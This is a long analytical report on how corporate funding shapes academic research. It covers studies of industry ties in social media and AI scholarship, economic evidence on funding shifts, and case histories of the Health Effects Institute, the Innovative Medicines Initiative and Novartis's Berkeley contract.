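Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose to fund researchers who already shared the companies' priorities, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Either would skew the field, but stronger protection for professors' independence would help only with the first.

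A few well-connected teams that study false headlines could also produce much of the gap. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Close collaborators tend to cite the same work, so the method would put their papers in the same cluster.

Differences between disciplines are another possible explanation. Words about the structure and dynamics of networks distinguished the platform cluster. Researchers who build mathematical models of networks may not need a company's money or help, while psychologists who run large experiments need to pay participants.

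The search for ties may also have been uneven, because the team relied partly on lists of grants that Meta and Google had announced. If those companies publicised their misinformation grants more than their other grants, the search would have found more ties in that cluster. When the team checked the published CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. The 49% is therefore probably too low, and nobody knows whether the missing ties would widen or narrow the gap between topics.

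Firsthand testimony supports the idea that companies avoid some questions about their platforms. Michael Wagner was the independent observer of a large project in which academics and Meta studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he says that Meta paid for the work and didn't let the researchers design studies that required new engineering to change how Facebook worked.

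Meta had that power because it controlled the data. Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that scientists can buy a food or a drug and test it themselves, but can't examine a platform's algorithm without the company's cooperation. AI falls somewhere between the two, since anyone can test a public chatbot.

Social media companies also have a clearer stake in the research than most members of an AI institute, so the study is a better guide to what Google might want from Vector than to what a pension fund might want. Following the same researchers before and after their first company grant would show whether they changed subject. Bak-Coleman's team didn't do this, and it hasn't released its data because the data would identify individuals.

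### The tobacco comparison and its critics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) brought to a wide audience the argument that technology companies were shaping academic research. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. The paper compares how the two industries used academic funding to improve their image, influence universities' decisions and events, shape scientists' questions, and find academics who already agreed with them.

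In 1986, the tobacco industry's research council claimed to have spent more than US$130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that work was good, but lawyers often decided what to fund, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

Another example, closer to a membership fee, is Imperial Tobacco's regular sponsorship of a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. The company withheld the money after the faculty's students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A sponsor can punish a university in this way without any contractual right over its research.

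Abdalla and Abdalla looked for funding from technology companies in the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the direct funding of 149.

| Professors with known funding | Had received direct funding from a large technology company |
|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) |

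"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined academics' financial ties to large technology companies. Including past jobs, internships and graduate funding raised the number of professors with ties to 125 of 148 overall and 32 of 33 among those with an ethics paper. The study also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with such a tie.

These counts show that links were common, but they are weak evidence that companies steered research. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than other AI professors, so the table gives no sign that companies singled them out. Professors counted as funded if they had received even one award at any point in their careers. Funding was unknown for 118 professors, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. All four universities are among the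 richest in the field. The study didn't test whether funded professors chose different topics or reached different conclusions.

Abdalla and Abdalla also discuss the Vector Institute, which then got about a third of its money from industry. They write that it had stayed largely quiet about ethical problems caused by its funders and that its work treated fairness as a mathematical problem. They accept that funding may not be the reason, and they do not compare Vector with an institute that has only public money. Vector's later evaluation work, which rated a sponsor's model as less safe than rival models, somewhat weakens their criticism.

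The main objection to the tobacco comparison is that cigarettes kill their users, while AI brings large benefits. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people see technology companies as good for society overall and that their harms are harder to trace. They chose the comparison partly to provoke, because colleagues who trusted peer review to prevent bias took the problem more seriously when they imagined a tobacco company paying. The comparison is useful for starting an argument, but it is a poor way to estimate how much corporate funding affects research.

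They also noted that the evidence of tobacco companies' intentions came from lawsuits, and that nothing similar existed for technology companies. Similar evidence emerged in October 2026, when a court case over harm to young users made internal Meta documents public. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta aimed to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health.

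The documents also describe attempts to control research questions. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who co-wrote the study of 295 articles, quotes them in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026). Meta's researchers complained that company lawyers were trying to block or redesign the researchers' study of young people with the University of Chicago. They asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only positive outcomes. Other documents discuss working with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore".

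These documents are stronger evidence of Meta's intent than any count of papers, but the published extracts don't show what Meta achieved. O'Connor reports in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026) that academics who work with technology companies had called her group's research polemical and unfair to good researchers at Meta.

The documents also led people to suspect researchers who had only agreed with the company. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who had criticised Haidt's book, wrote in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026) that Meta doesn't fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, checked the unsealed notes and found no direct reference to her. One executive hoped for a hostile article from a writer, apparently the statistician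 Andrew Gelman, but Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. Academics can reach conclusions that suit a company without its help, so studies of influence need evidence of a tie as well as a convenient finding.

### Undisclosed ties

Because each study counts something different, their headline figures can't be compared as if they measured one thing.

| Study | Sign of company involvement | Share of papers |
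|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Authors thank a company for funding | 9% at ten AI conferences in 2022 |
| Aitken and colleagues | At least one author works at a company | 44% of 100 papers at one conference in 2022 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Recent funding, job or joint paper | 49% of 295 social media papers |

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) estimates that about one in three peer-reviewed papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, has a conflict of interest. The share is higher at the leading conferences. The paper takes no position on whether such conflicts do harm.

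In the social media study, 49% of papers had a company tie but only 20% disclosed one, so nearly a third had a tie that readers couldn't see. Authors don't seem to be hiding one kind of tie, since disclosed and undisclosed ties included similar mixtures of funding, jobs and joint papers. Many may not think that an old joint paper counts. The disclosure rate hasn't clearly improved over time.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found company links among editors and reviewers. Of the academic editors, 34% had a link, and they handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers mentioned these editors' links. Of the few reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent company ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, the team estimated that only one paper in five had no company link among its authors, editors or reviewers.

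*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, reports that a 2024 article on AI regulation had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell work at MIT's CSAIL and at Mila, which both have company members, so membership did not prevent them from publishing the criticism.

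These rules don't cover corporate membership. Bak-Coleman's team searched for money, jobs and joint papers that linked an author to a company, and warns that it couldn't detect unrestricted gifts. The search would normally miss a company's payment to an author's institute. Yet the team's own declaration of interests mentions that Microsoft had given money and computing credits to a centre where two of them work. If Vector's professors did the same, their papers would name the sponsors whose fees support the institute.

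Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have already published and correct papers that broke their rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals a conflict and would prefer to cut the financial links. Heiss and Freiling suggest an independent agency that collects companies' money and decides which projects receive it. An institute that pools membership fees already does part of this, but its directors still have to persuade the same companies to renew their memberships.

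### Who pays for academic safety research

No study published in 2026 appears to have counted who funds academic papers on AI safety. The closest is *Studying People to Study AI*, which observes that past grants for AI safety mainly supported technical work on alignment. Its examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Because a company and a government made similar choices, a university's emphasis on alignment isn't by itself evidence of company influence. Research with human participants costs more, and the paper recommends that funders account for this when setting grant sizes.

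The missing count would not be hard to make. Strauss and colleagues have already identified 795 safety and reliability papers with authors at the six universities. Researchers could list the funders named in the papers' acknowledgements, as Gnewuch and colleagues did, and add the company members of every institute the authors thank or belong to. They could then check whether papers funded by companies, directly or through an institute, address bias and other harms in use less often than other papers.

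## Studies of sudden changes in funding

Even a full count of who pays for AI safety papers would not show whether the money changed what researchers study, because companies choose whom to fund. Suppose a university has 100 AI professors, 20 of whom study harms from deployed AI, and companies fund 30 of the other 80. A survey would find that none of the funded professors study those harms, while 20 of the 70 unfunded ones (29%) do, even though no professor had changed subject.

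Economists try to get round this by studying funding changes that researchers did not cause. If an agency cuts one program to pay for another, the scientists who relied on the first lose money for reasons unrelated to their talent, interests or contacts in industry. Comparing how their work changes with how unaffected colleagues' work changes over the same years gives a better estimate of the funding's effect. Most of this evidence concerns life scientists and individual grants, so it applies only indirectly to AI institutes and their members.

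### Cuts in federal programs

Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), used records from 22 American universities that list everyone paid from a research grant between 2001 and 2017. They linked these people to patents, biomedical papers and tax records. They found 61 federal programs whose research funding had not changed sharply for two years, then fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 researchers who had depended on these programs with 16,700 whose programs never had a cut that large.

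Before the cuts, the two groups had similar funding, papers and patents. Interviews and case studies suggested that agencies usually made these cuts to spend more on another program that year. If the fields had been running out of ideas, patenting and start-up formation in the matching fields of the wider economy might also have changed, but they did not.

The programs recovered within three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed lower for longer.

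| Outcome for affected researchers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that usually receive some | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic science | −26% |
| Publications later cited in patents | +29% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm | −80% |

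Researchers turned to private money, but it replaced only a small part of the federal money they lost. A hypothetical researcher with US$80,000 a year in federal money and US$13,000 in private money, close to the average mix in the sample, would lose US$22,400 from a 28% federal cut. A 29% rise in private money would bring in about US$3,800, a sixth of that loss.

The 29% estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 75%. There is firmer evidence that private sources' share of funding rose, by about three percentage points. But "private" includes non-profit organisations, so some of the new money may have come from charities.

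The lost papers were mostly the more basic and more cited ones, while the extra patents were cited less than average. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is who owns the results. Federal grants let researchers publish their results or build a company on them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, developed Google's search algorithm as Stanford students on a federal grant. Companies usually negotiate for rights to the results, and one contract with a New York medical school gave the company ownership of all of them. Of the patents from the researchers' work that private firms held, more than 40% belonged to a firm that had funded the researchers, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

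That explanation doesn't fit membership fees well, because they buy no such rights at Vector or Stanford. It applies better to the separate research agreements that members can sign with individual professors. The study also can't fully separate the effect of taking private money from the effect of having less money, and it didn't sort papers by subject in a way that would show whether researchers avoided awkward questions.

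### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change the direction of their research. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their earlier work, and extra money made less difference. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

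According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a small difference in topic, takes four times the funds, or an extra US$1 million a year. Since the extra money is three times the original sum, a scientist who would apply for about US$333,000 a year to work on her usual subject would need about US$1.33 million to move a little way from it.

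Members at Stanford can direct less than the extra million. The AI Lab's token would cover less than a tenth of it, and the wallet in HAI's US$1 million tier just over half. If AI professors were as hard to move to a new topic as these life scientists, a company would do better to find someone already working on its problem than to pay someone else to take it up. This supports Holman and Bruner's selection model.

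AI professors would probably change subject for less money than biologists. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and staff, whereas a computer scientist can often switch benchmarks and keep the same machines. Myers's figure is also an average, so some professors would need much less. Students have little earlier work to abandon, so having a company expert mentor a doctoral student could have more influence per dollar than giving a grant to the student's supervisor.

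The high cost of getting scientists to change topics is also a problem for governments that want more safety research. At the price Myers estimated, moving ten established professors one small step towards it would cost about US$10 million a year, so training new researchers might be cheaper. However, Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

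### Two teams with the same discovery

Other evidence suggests that working with companies can help academic research. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, addressed the selection problem by comparing scientists who had made the same discovery at about the same time. In September 2003, for instance, the journal *Cell* published two papers on how HIV leaves an infected cell, one from a team at Harvard and the other from academics at Utah and Heidelberg working with Myriad Pharmaceuticals.

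The sample had 33 such discoveries, mostly in the life sciences. In each, at least one academic team had a company partner and at least one did not. Bikard and colleagues counted the later papers in which each team's lead academic built on the discovery. Lead academics whose teams had company partners wrote 37% more of these papers, about eight extra each. They didn't publish less on other subjects, and they took out fewer patents.

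The gain came almost entirely from discoveries with high commercial potential and from company partners more than ten years old. Academics who worked with start-ups did no better than those with no company partner. The gain also looks smaller in the raw numbers, where the academic with a company partner wrote more follow-up papers in only 59% of cases. The 37% estimate comes from applying a statistical model to 72 papers and adjusting for past output and other differences. The result for patents is weaker still, because it lost statistical significance under two alternative models.

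Babina's results on patents and papers seem to conflict with Bikard's partly because Babina's team studied researchers who had lost funding, while Bikard's team studied researchers who had gained a corporate partner. The partner could also do the commercial work, and 13 of the companies obtained patents that built on the shared discoveries. A scientist at a large drug company told Bikard's team that the company sent specially bred mice to university laboratories, which ran experiments it couldn't do alone. An AI developer could similarly give academics access to an unreleased model or to records of how people use its products.

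Industry funding without a working partnership had no such benefit. In a larger sample of 540 shared discoveries, academics with industry grants were no more productive afterwards than those without them. A bank that pays Vector a fee and sends staff to training sessions is much more like a grant-giver than like Myriad. Mila's partners may be more like Myriad, since they co-wrote a third of its researchers' papers.

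The design also can't show whether company ties had affected the teams' choice of question, because both teams had already reached the same discovery. It can show that a company partner doesn't reduce an academic's output on a subject that interests the company, but studies of harm that no company wants to fund would never enter the sample.

The sociologist James Evans studied the choice of topics more directly in *Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More* (2010), which covers research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists use as a standard laboratory species. Industry sponsorship was associated with looser, more speculative work at the edges of the field, while government money supported concentrated work at its centre. Company money might therefore lead AI researchers into less crowded subjects, which could include neglected risks. But an unusual topic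 is not necessarily unwelcome to a sponsor, and companies may have sought out plant biologists who already worked at the edges.

### An institute that loses a funder

Babina's estimates suggest what might happen if an institute's core grant were cut. If Vector's government funding fell by 28% from its 2024–25 level and its company funding rose by 29%, its revenue would drop by about 10%, to C$33.3 million, and companies' share of it would rise from 25% to 35%. About half of that rise would happen even if companies paid no more, because total revenue would be smaller. If companies decided how 40% of their payments were spent, the share of the budget they controlled would grow from 10% to 14%.

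Company money might not rise after a cut in public funding, because Vector's sponsors mostly want training, recruits and advice, and the cut gives them no reason to want more of these. Some might leave if the cut left fewer staff to serve them. The larger change could then come from Vector's efforts to keep its sponsors.

A deep cut can also drive people out of universities. US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Gross reports in *Retreating from Science* that young scientists who had relied on it in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. An AI institute would face the same risk, and companies could hire its researchers without paying for any of its research. Those with the least secure jobs, such as postdocs, would be the most likely to leave, while a professor employed by the University of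 Toronto would keep a salary.

A second funder can reduce the damage from an interrupted grant. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of interruptions in grants from the National Institutes of Health. Staff in laboratories with a single grant became more likely to leave universities, but employment did not change for staff in laboratories with more than one. Membership fees could also protect an institute whose public grant arrived late, which is a good reason for a safety group to want some company money. Vector's reserves offer similar protection without a sponsor.

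The effects of members leaving are harder to predict from these studies, which mostly follow changes in public money. Myers's results suggest that established professors would keep working on much the same subjects, so research that had drifted towards members' interests would not quickly drift back. Bikard's results suggest that losing a company that shares data and writes papers with academics would reduce output more than losing one that only pays. An institute that replaced its members' fees with government money might also have to accept new priorities, as the pressure on the Alan Turing Institute to turn towards defence suggests.

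### The federal cuts of 2025 and computer science

The United States has since made much larger cuts than those Babina's team studied. Legal Planet's *How Trump's War on Research Hurts the US Economy* (2025), a blog post that strongly opposes the cuts, reports that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in university research grants by that August and had proposed cutting federal research funding almost in half.

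Computer science had a smaller funding cut in 2004, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computing research fell from US$214 million to US$123 million. According to Babina and colleagues, the government cited rising company funding as one reason. In that case company money helped cause the cut, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have confused cause and effect.

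Babina's figures may not apply to the recent cuts, because her team studied temporary cuts to one narrow program at a time, when few other researchers were looking for new money. After a broad cut, many professors approach the same companies at once, so each may get less, and companies can be choosier about topics. Computer scientists may find company funding more easily than biologists, because AI companies have money and a strong interest in their work. Computer scientists also have more chances to leave for a company job.

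Researchers could use Babina's method to measure the move to company money in computer science, comparing scientists who lost a federal grant with colleagues in the same department who did not. The comparison would be fair only if officials had not chosen which grants to cut by subject. If an agency cancelled a grant on algorithmic bias because it disliked the topic, the researcher's later move to other work would reflect the government's preferences as well as any company's.

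In Babina's data, the funding mix kept shifting for about three years after a cut, and papers in leading journals began to decline in the second year. On that schedule, the effects of a grant cancelled in 2025 would start to appear in publications in 2027. Even then, grant records would show only part of the shift in funding, because they can omit support provided as computing credits or access to models.

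## Case histories of jointly funded research

Grant records and publication counts show little about what happens when a funder dislikes a finding, or when no funder wants a subject studied. Some jointly funded programs have left a public record of both situations. These are individual cases, and most became well known because of a dispute or an unusual design, so they show the effects of particular rules and disputes but not how common those are.

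### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation, pays university scientists to study how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars, trucks and engines fund it jointly, so the manufacturers help pay for research on the harm their own products cause.

Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk he gave as president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), traces the institute to 1977, when the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of emissions. The EPA and the companies distrusted each other, and each produced defensive studies that did little to advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up a body that both sides could trust, and it opened in 1980. The companies had to do the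 research whether or not they joined, unlike an AI developer deciding whether to join an institute.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) and Greenbaum's talk, research passes through these stages:

1. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of HEI's board, none of whom may be affiliated with a sponsor.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without asking the sponsors.
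3. HEI writes a research plan every five years after consulting sponsors, other officials, campaign groups and scientists. Sponsors can also suggest ideas and comment on draft calls for proposals, but the research committee decides the final priorities.
4. Outside experts score the applications, the research committee chooses among them, and the board approves the choice.
5. The researchers must report every analysis they ran. The review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, writes a critique, and HEI publishes it with the report.

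HEI publishes negative results as well as positive ones and shares data with other researchers where privacy allows. Independent auditors check studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation. HEI takes no positions on policy because its board worries that people would read any later finding as a defence of them.

These rules protect a study's results better than they protect the choice of topics. A sponsor can't stop a study or soften a report, but the sponsors use the research plan to decide every five years whether to renew their funding. HEI therefore has to write a plan that both the regulator and the regulated companies will pay for. Each side can press for studies the other would rather avoid, which gives HEI some protection that an institute with only company members lacks.

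HEI's charter helps even more because it commits the institute to research on the health effects of emissions, so every project it funds is about harm. The Vector Institute and its sister institutes can spend a member's fee on almost anything in AI, so research on harm has to compete with other AI research for funding.

### The Six Cities re-analysis

HEI's best-known test involved two studies it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. A larger study using American Cancer Society data reached a similar conclusion. The EPA relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the studies' reliability, and Greenbaum lists the EPA, industry and Congress among those who called for a re-analysis.

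The Health Effects Institute (HEI) gave the reanalysis to a team led by Daniel Krewski, which had access to the original data. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*, the team first audited a sample of the data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models of risk.

The re-analysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. Vehicle makers had helped fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI), whose work strengthened the case for limits on pollution from their products. Critics had complained that they could not see the data, so HEI gave one trusted team full access and published what it found, while the participants' records stayed private. AI companies also cite privacy when outsiders ask for usage logs, and a similar arrangement could address that objection.

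The case is strong evidence that funding did not affect the studies' results, but it is weaker evidence about whether funding affects which questions researchers study. Powerful people on both sides wanted this question answered, companies had reason to hope that the studies would fail, and nobody had to persuade a reluctant sponsor to take up a new subject.

The annual report of the Health Effects Institute (HEI, 2025) describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while short-term local measures against congestion had little effect. HEI also has a separate energy program, funded by the EPA, oil and gas companies and private foundations. In that program, Meredith Franklin's team found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas,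 New Mexico and Colorado. Another team reported that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes seems to help keep exposures below levels of concern, a result the industry could welcome.

These summaries come from HEI, which has an interest in presenting itself as impartial. But the reports and critiques are public, so readers can check them.

### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

HEI presents balanced funding from government and industry as one of its main safeguards, but its accounts show that a government can quickly upset that balance.

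| Year to June | 2024 (US$ million) | 2025 (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

The EPA's total contribution rose from 52% to 56% of revenue. In the original air pollution program, though, its grants fell by almost half while industry's payments hardly moved. If all the industry money went to that program, companies paid US$2.36 for every dollar from the EPA, up from US$1.22 the year before. The true ratio may be lower, because HEI also has supporters in the oil industry and the accounts don't divide industry money by program.

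Part of the fall came from a gap between grants. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records a grant of US$25 million that ended in March 2025, the same amount the EPA gave for the previous five years. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, lists the next grant as US$15 million from September 2025 to August 2030. HEI had no core grant for the five months in between, and the new one is worth US$3 million a year, down from US$5 million.

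The cut shows that a rule against industry outspending government protects independence only while the government keeps paying. If companies keep paying about US$5.25 million a year, they will supply nearly two-thirds of HEI's joint funding. If HEI restores the balance by asking them for only US$3 million, it will lose another US$2.25 million a year.

HEI has little money in reserve. Its net assets fell by US$2.5 million in the year to June 2025, to US$5.9 million, and donors had restricted the use of all but US$2.1 million of that. Vector's reserves exceed its total revenue for a year.

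Some companies may also have left. The Health Effects Institute's undated web page *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, while the 2025 annual report lists 19, omitting Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR. Industry contributions stayed almost level, so the remaining companies may have paid more, or those five may have paid little.

The grant came at a bad time for public research on pollution. The administration asked Congress to cut the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2026 budget by 54%, to US$4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* says that the spending bill covering the EPA rejected the proposed cuts. The agency still went ahead with reorganising its science. Reilly (2025), in *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence*, reported that the agency planned to dissolve its Office of Research and Development,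 which HEI's website lists as a sponsor. Officials had also cancelled a project on how heat and air pollution together affect children in New York, saying that it no longer matched the administration's priorities.

HEI's new grant came from a different office, one that handles air and radiation. HigherGov's copy of the award lists the agency goals it serves, including restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. The work description still leaves the choice of studies to HEI's independent committees, so the goals may just be labels that officials attach to every award. They could matter more at the next renewal, when HEI has to write a plan that the same government will support.

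In 2026 HEI expected to start studies on the reliability of satellite measurements of air pollution and to fund one early-career researcher. It also plans to assess the combined effects of data centres on people who live near them. No AI developer is on its list of sponsors, so an institute that AI companies don't fund may study a harm that the AI industry partly causes.

### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

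The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and Europe's drug companies, let the companies choose the research subjects. It ran two programs from 2008, with budgets of €2 billion and up to €3.276 billion. The EU provided half, and the rest came mainly from members of EFPIA, the industry's European federation. Companies contributed mostly in kind, through staff time, materials and equipment. They received no EU money, which went to universities, small firms, patient groups and regulators.

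*The Innovative Medicines Initiative* (Laverty and Meulien 2019), written by IMI's executive director and its head of scientific operations, describes how IMI chose and funded research topics. Companies agreed on a shared problem within a published agenda based on World Health Organization priorities and decided what resources to commit, and the EU matched that amount. The European Commission, a scientific committee and representatives of member states commented on the topic, and the governing board, which included the Commission and the industry, had to approve it.

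Universities and other applicants then competed in teams. Independent experts ranked their short proposals, and the winning team joined the companies that had written the topic to prepare a full proposal, which experts also reviewed. The experts therefore had a real say in who did the research, but only after the companies had chosen the topic.

By the formula for directed money, IMI is an extreme case. Companies supplied half the budget and chose where it went, and the matching rule sent the public half to the same topics, so the companies' choices determined where nearly all the project money went. The Commission could refuse a topic but could not launch one unless companies committed resources to it. The companies' control was not quite complete, because organisations outside the industry could join as associated partners and have their contributions matched.

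The companies did use some of their power for safety research. One project, SAFE-T, looked for early signs in the body that a drug is causing damage. Another, eTOX, built a database from old toxicology reports, including those held by all the participating drug companies, to improve computer predictions of whether new compounds would be poisonous. These projects fit the argument that companies will pool money for tests that none of them would fund alone. The companies also shared private records that an academic could not have obtained with a government grant.

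IMI also eased two early worries, that companies would block papers and that they would keep the inventions. Laverty and Meulien count 4,938 publications from IMI projects between 2010 and 2018, cited at nearly twice the world average. They run the program they are praising, and a count of papers can't show which topics companies turned down, but so many papers make widespread suppression of results unlikely.

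### What IMI's participants said

North, Hofmann-Apitius and colleagues (2023), in *Models and methods*, asked six leaders of IMI projects on brain disorders and research data what they thought of the arrangement. The six projects received about €182 million, roughly 3% of IMI's total. The leaders were enthusiastic about collaboration and said they could not have done the same work with other funding. Several liked the companies' control of the agenda. One said eminent academics had less influence than in other schemes and called this "a key to its success!"

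The project leaders complained about paperwork and about projects that could not continue after the money ended. Matching academics to companies did not always work either. Some of the leaders also co-wrote the review, and its senior author had helped with all six projects, so it is a participants' account rather than an outside evaluation.

Hawksworth, Salih and colleagues (2023), in *Participating in innovative medicines initiative funded neurodegenerative disorder projects*, surveyed people in 18 IMI projects on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Among 42 respondents from outside the large drug companies, 26 (62%) said taking part had expanded their existing lines of research, and 19 (45%) said it had created new ones. Most described the change to their department as slight or moderate, and four called it radical.

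Respondents reported that joint funding had changed what they studied, on subjects that companies had chosen. The sample was small, drawn from a network of some 270 organisations, and the people who answered may have been the ones with most to report. IMI also paid for the survey. Respondents weren't asked what they had stopped doing to make room, so the survey doesn't show whether joint funding displaced research that companies don't want.

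### The dispute over epidemic preparedness

The sharpest criticism of IMI concerned a topic that never became a project. In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates reported that the Commission had proposed work on epidemic preparedness in 2017. The work would have developed ways to test vaccines against dangerous viruses, as far as possible before an outbreak, so that regulators could approve them faster. The companies did not take up the proposal. The groups argued that public money had gone to subjects the industry would have paid for anyway, while an obvious public need went unmet.

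IMI replied that it had not neglected infectious disease. It had run a program on Ebola, and since 2015 it had funded ZAPI, a project on responding quickly to viruses that jump from animals to people. ZAPI's work included the MERS coronavirus, a relative of the one that causes Covid-19. In March 2020 IMI also opened an emergency call for coronavirus treatments and tests.

The reply answers the charge that IMI ignored epidemics, but it does not explain why a specific proposal from the partner supplying half the money was not taken up. Commercial incentives could explain this without any bad faith. A vaccine for a disease that has not yet spread has no customers, so a company has little reason to assign staff to it. IMI listed such market failures among the problems it existed to solve, and it did fund work on antibiotic resistance, another subject with poor commercial prospects. But turning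 a public need into a project still depended on companies volunteering.

Nobody can say whether the rejected project would have helped in 2020, because better testing methods would have saved time only if they had worked on the new virus.

IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, has a budget of €2.4 billion, about half of it from the EU. Hawksworth and colleagues report that €200 million comes from life science industries beyond the original industry partners. Including more kinds of company widens the range of interests represented, though the added interests are all commercial.

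### Novartis at Berkeley

In November 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, signed a contract with a research arm of Novartis, a Swiss drug and agricultural firm. The company agreed to pay the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology US$25 million over five years, and the agreement covered most of the department. The department had looked for a corporate partner itself and invited several companies to compete.

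Novartis got the first right to negotiate licences on about a third of the department's discoveries, roughly in line with its share of the research budget. That right could cover discoveries made with public money. The company also held two of the five seats on the committee that distributed its funds, and it could ask for papers to be delayed for a limited time while it considered patents. In return, professors got access to the company's private genetic data, on condition that they kept it confidential.

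Novartis had no right to assign topics, and the professors wrote the proposals. The contract is therefore a useful case for AI institutes, where members also tend to suggest topics rather than assign them. But it gave Novartis much more weight than any Vector sponsor has, along with rights to inventions, which neither Vector nor Stanford sells with a membership.

Many professors elsewhere in the university objected, and Berkeley's faculty senate asked for an outside evaluation. A team at Michigan State University led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch studied the agreement and reported in 2004, after it had ended. The team found little sign of the feared change in the department's research. The committee had spread the money widely among the professors taking part, who mostly used it for the basic research they were already doing. The company gained little commercially, and the great benefits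 that supporters had promised did not arrive.

This result is consistent with evidence from American life scientists that established researchers rarely change subject for modest sums. But the company's interest changed during the contract. Novartis merged its agricultural business into a new company, Syngenta, in 2000, and neither side renewed the agreement when it expired in 2003. A funder that had stayed interested and expected to renew might have influenced the research more. Five years is also a short time for funding to change research by attracting new students and staff.

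The clearest harm was to Ignacio Chapela, an ecologist in the same college but outside the department, who had been a leading critic of the contract. In 2001 he and David Quist reported in *Nature* that genes from engineered crops had reached native maize in Mexico. Other scientists attacked their methods, and the journal later said the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publication. Berkeley denied Chapela tenure in 2003 and reversed the decision in 2005.

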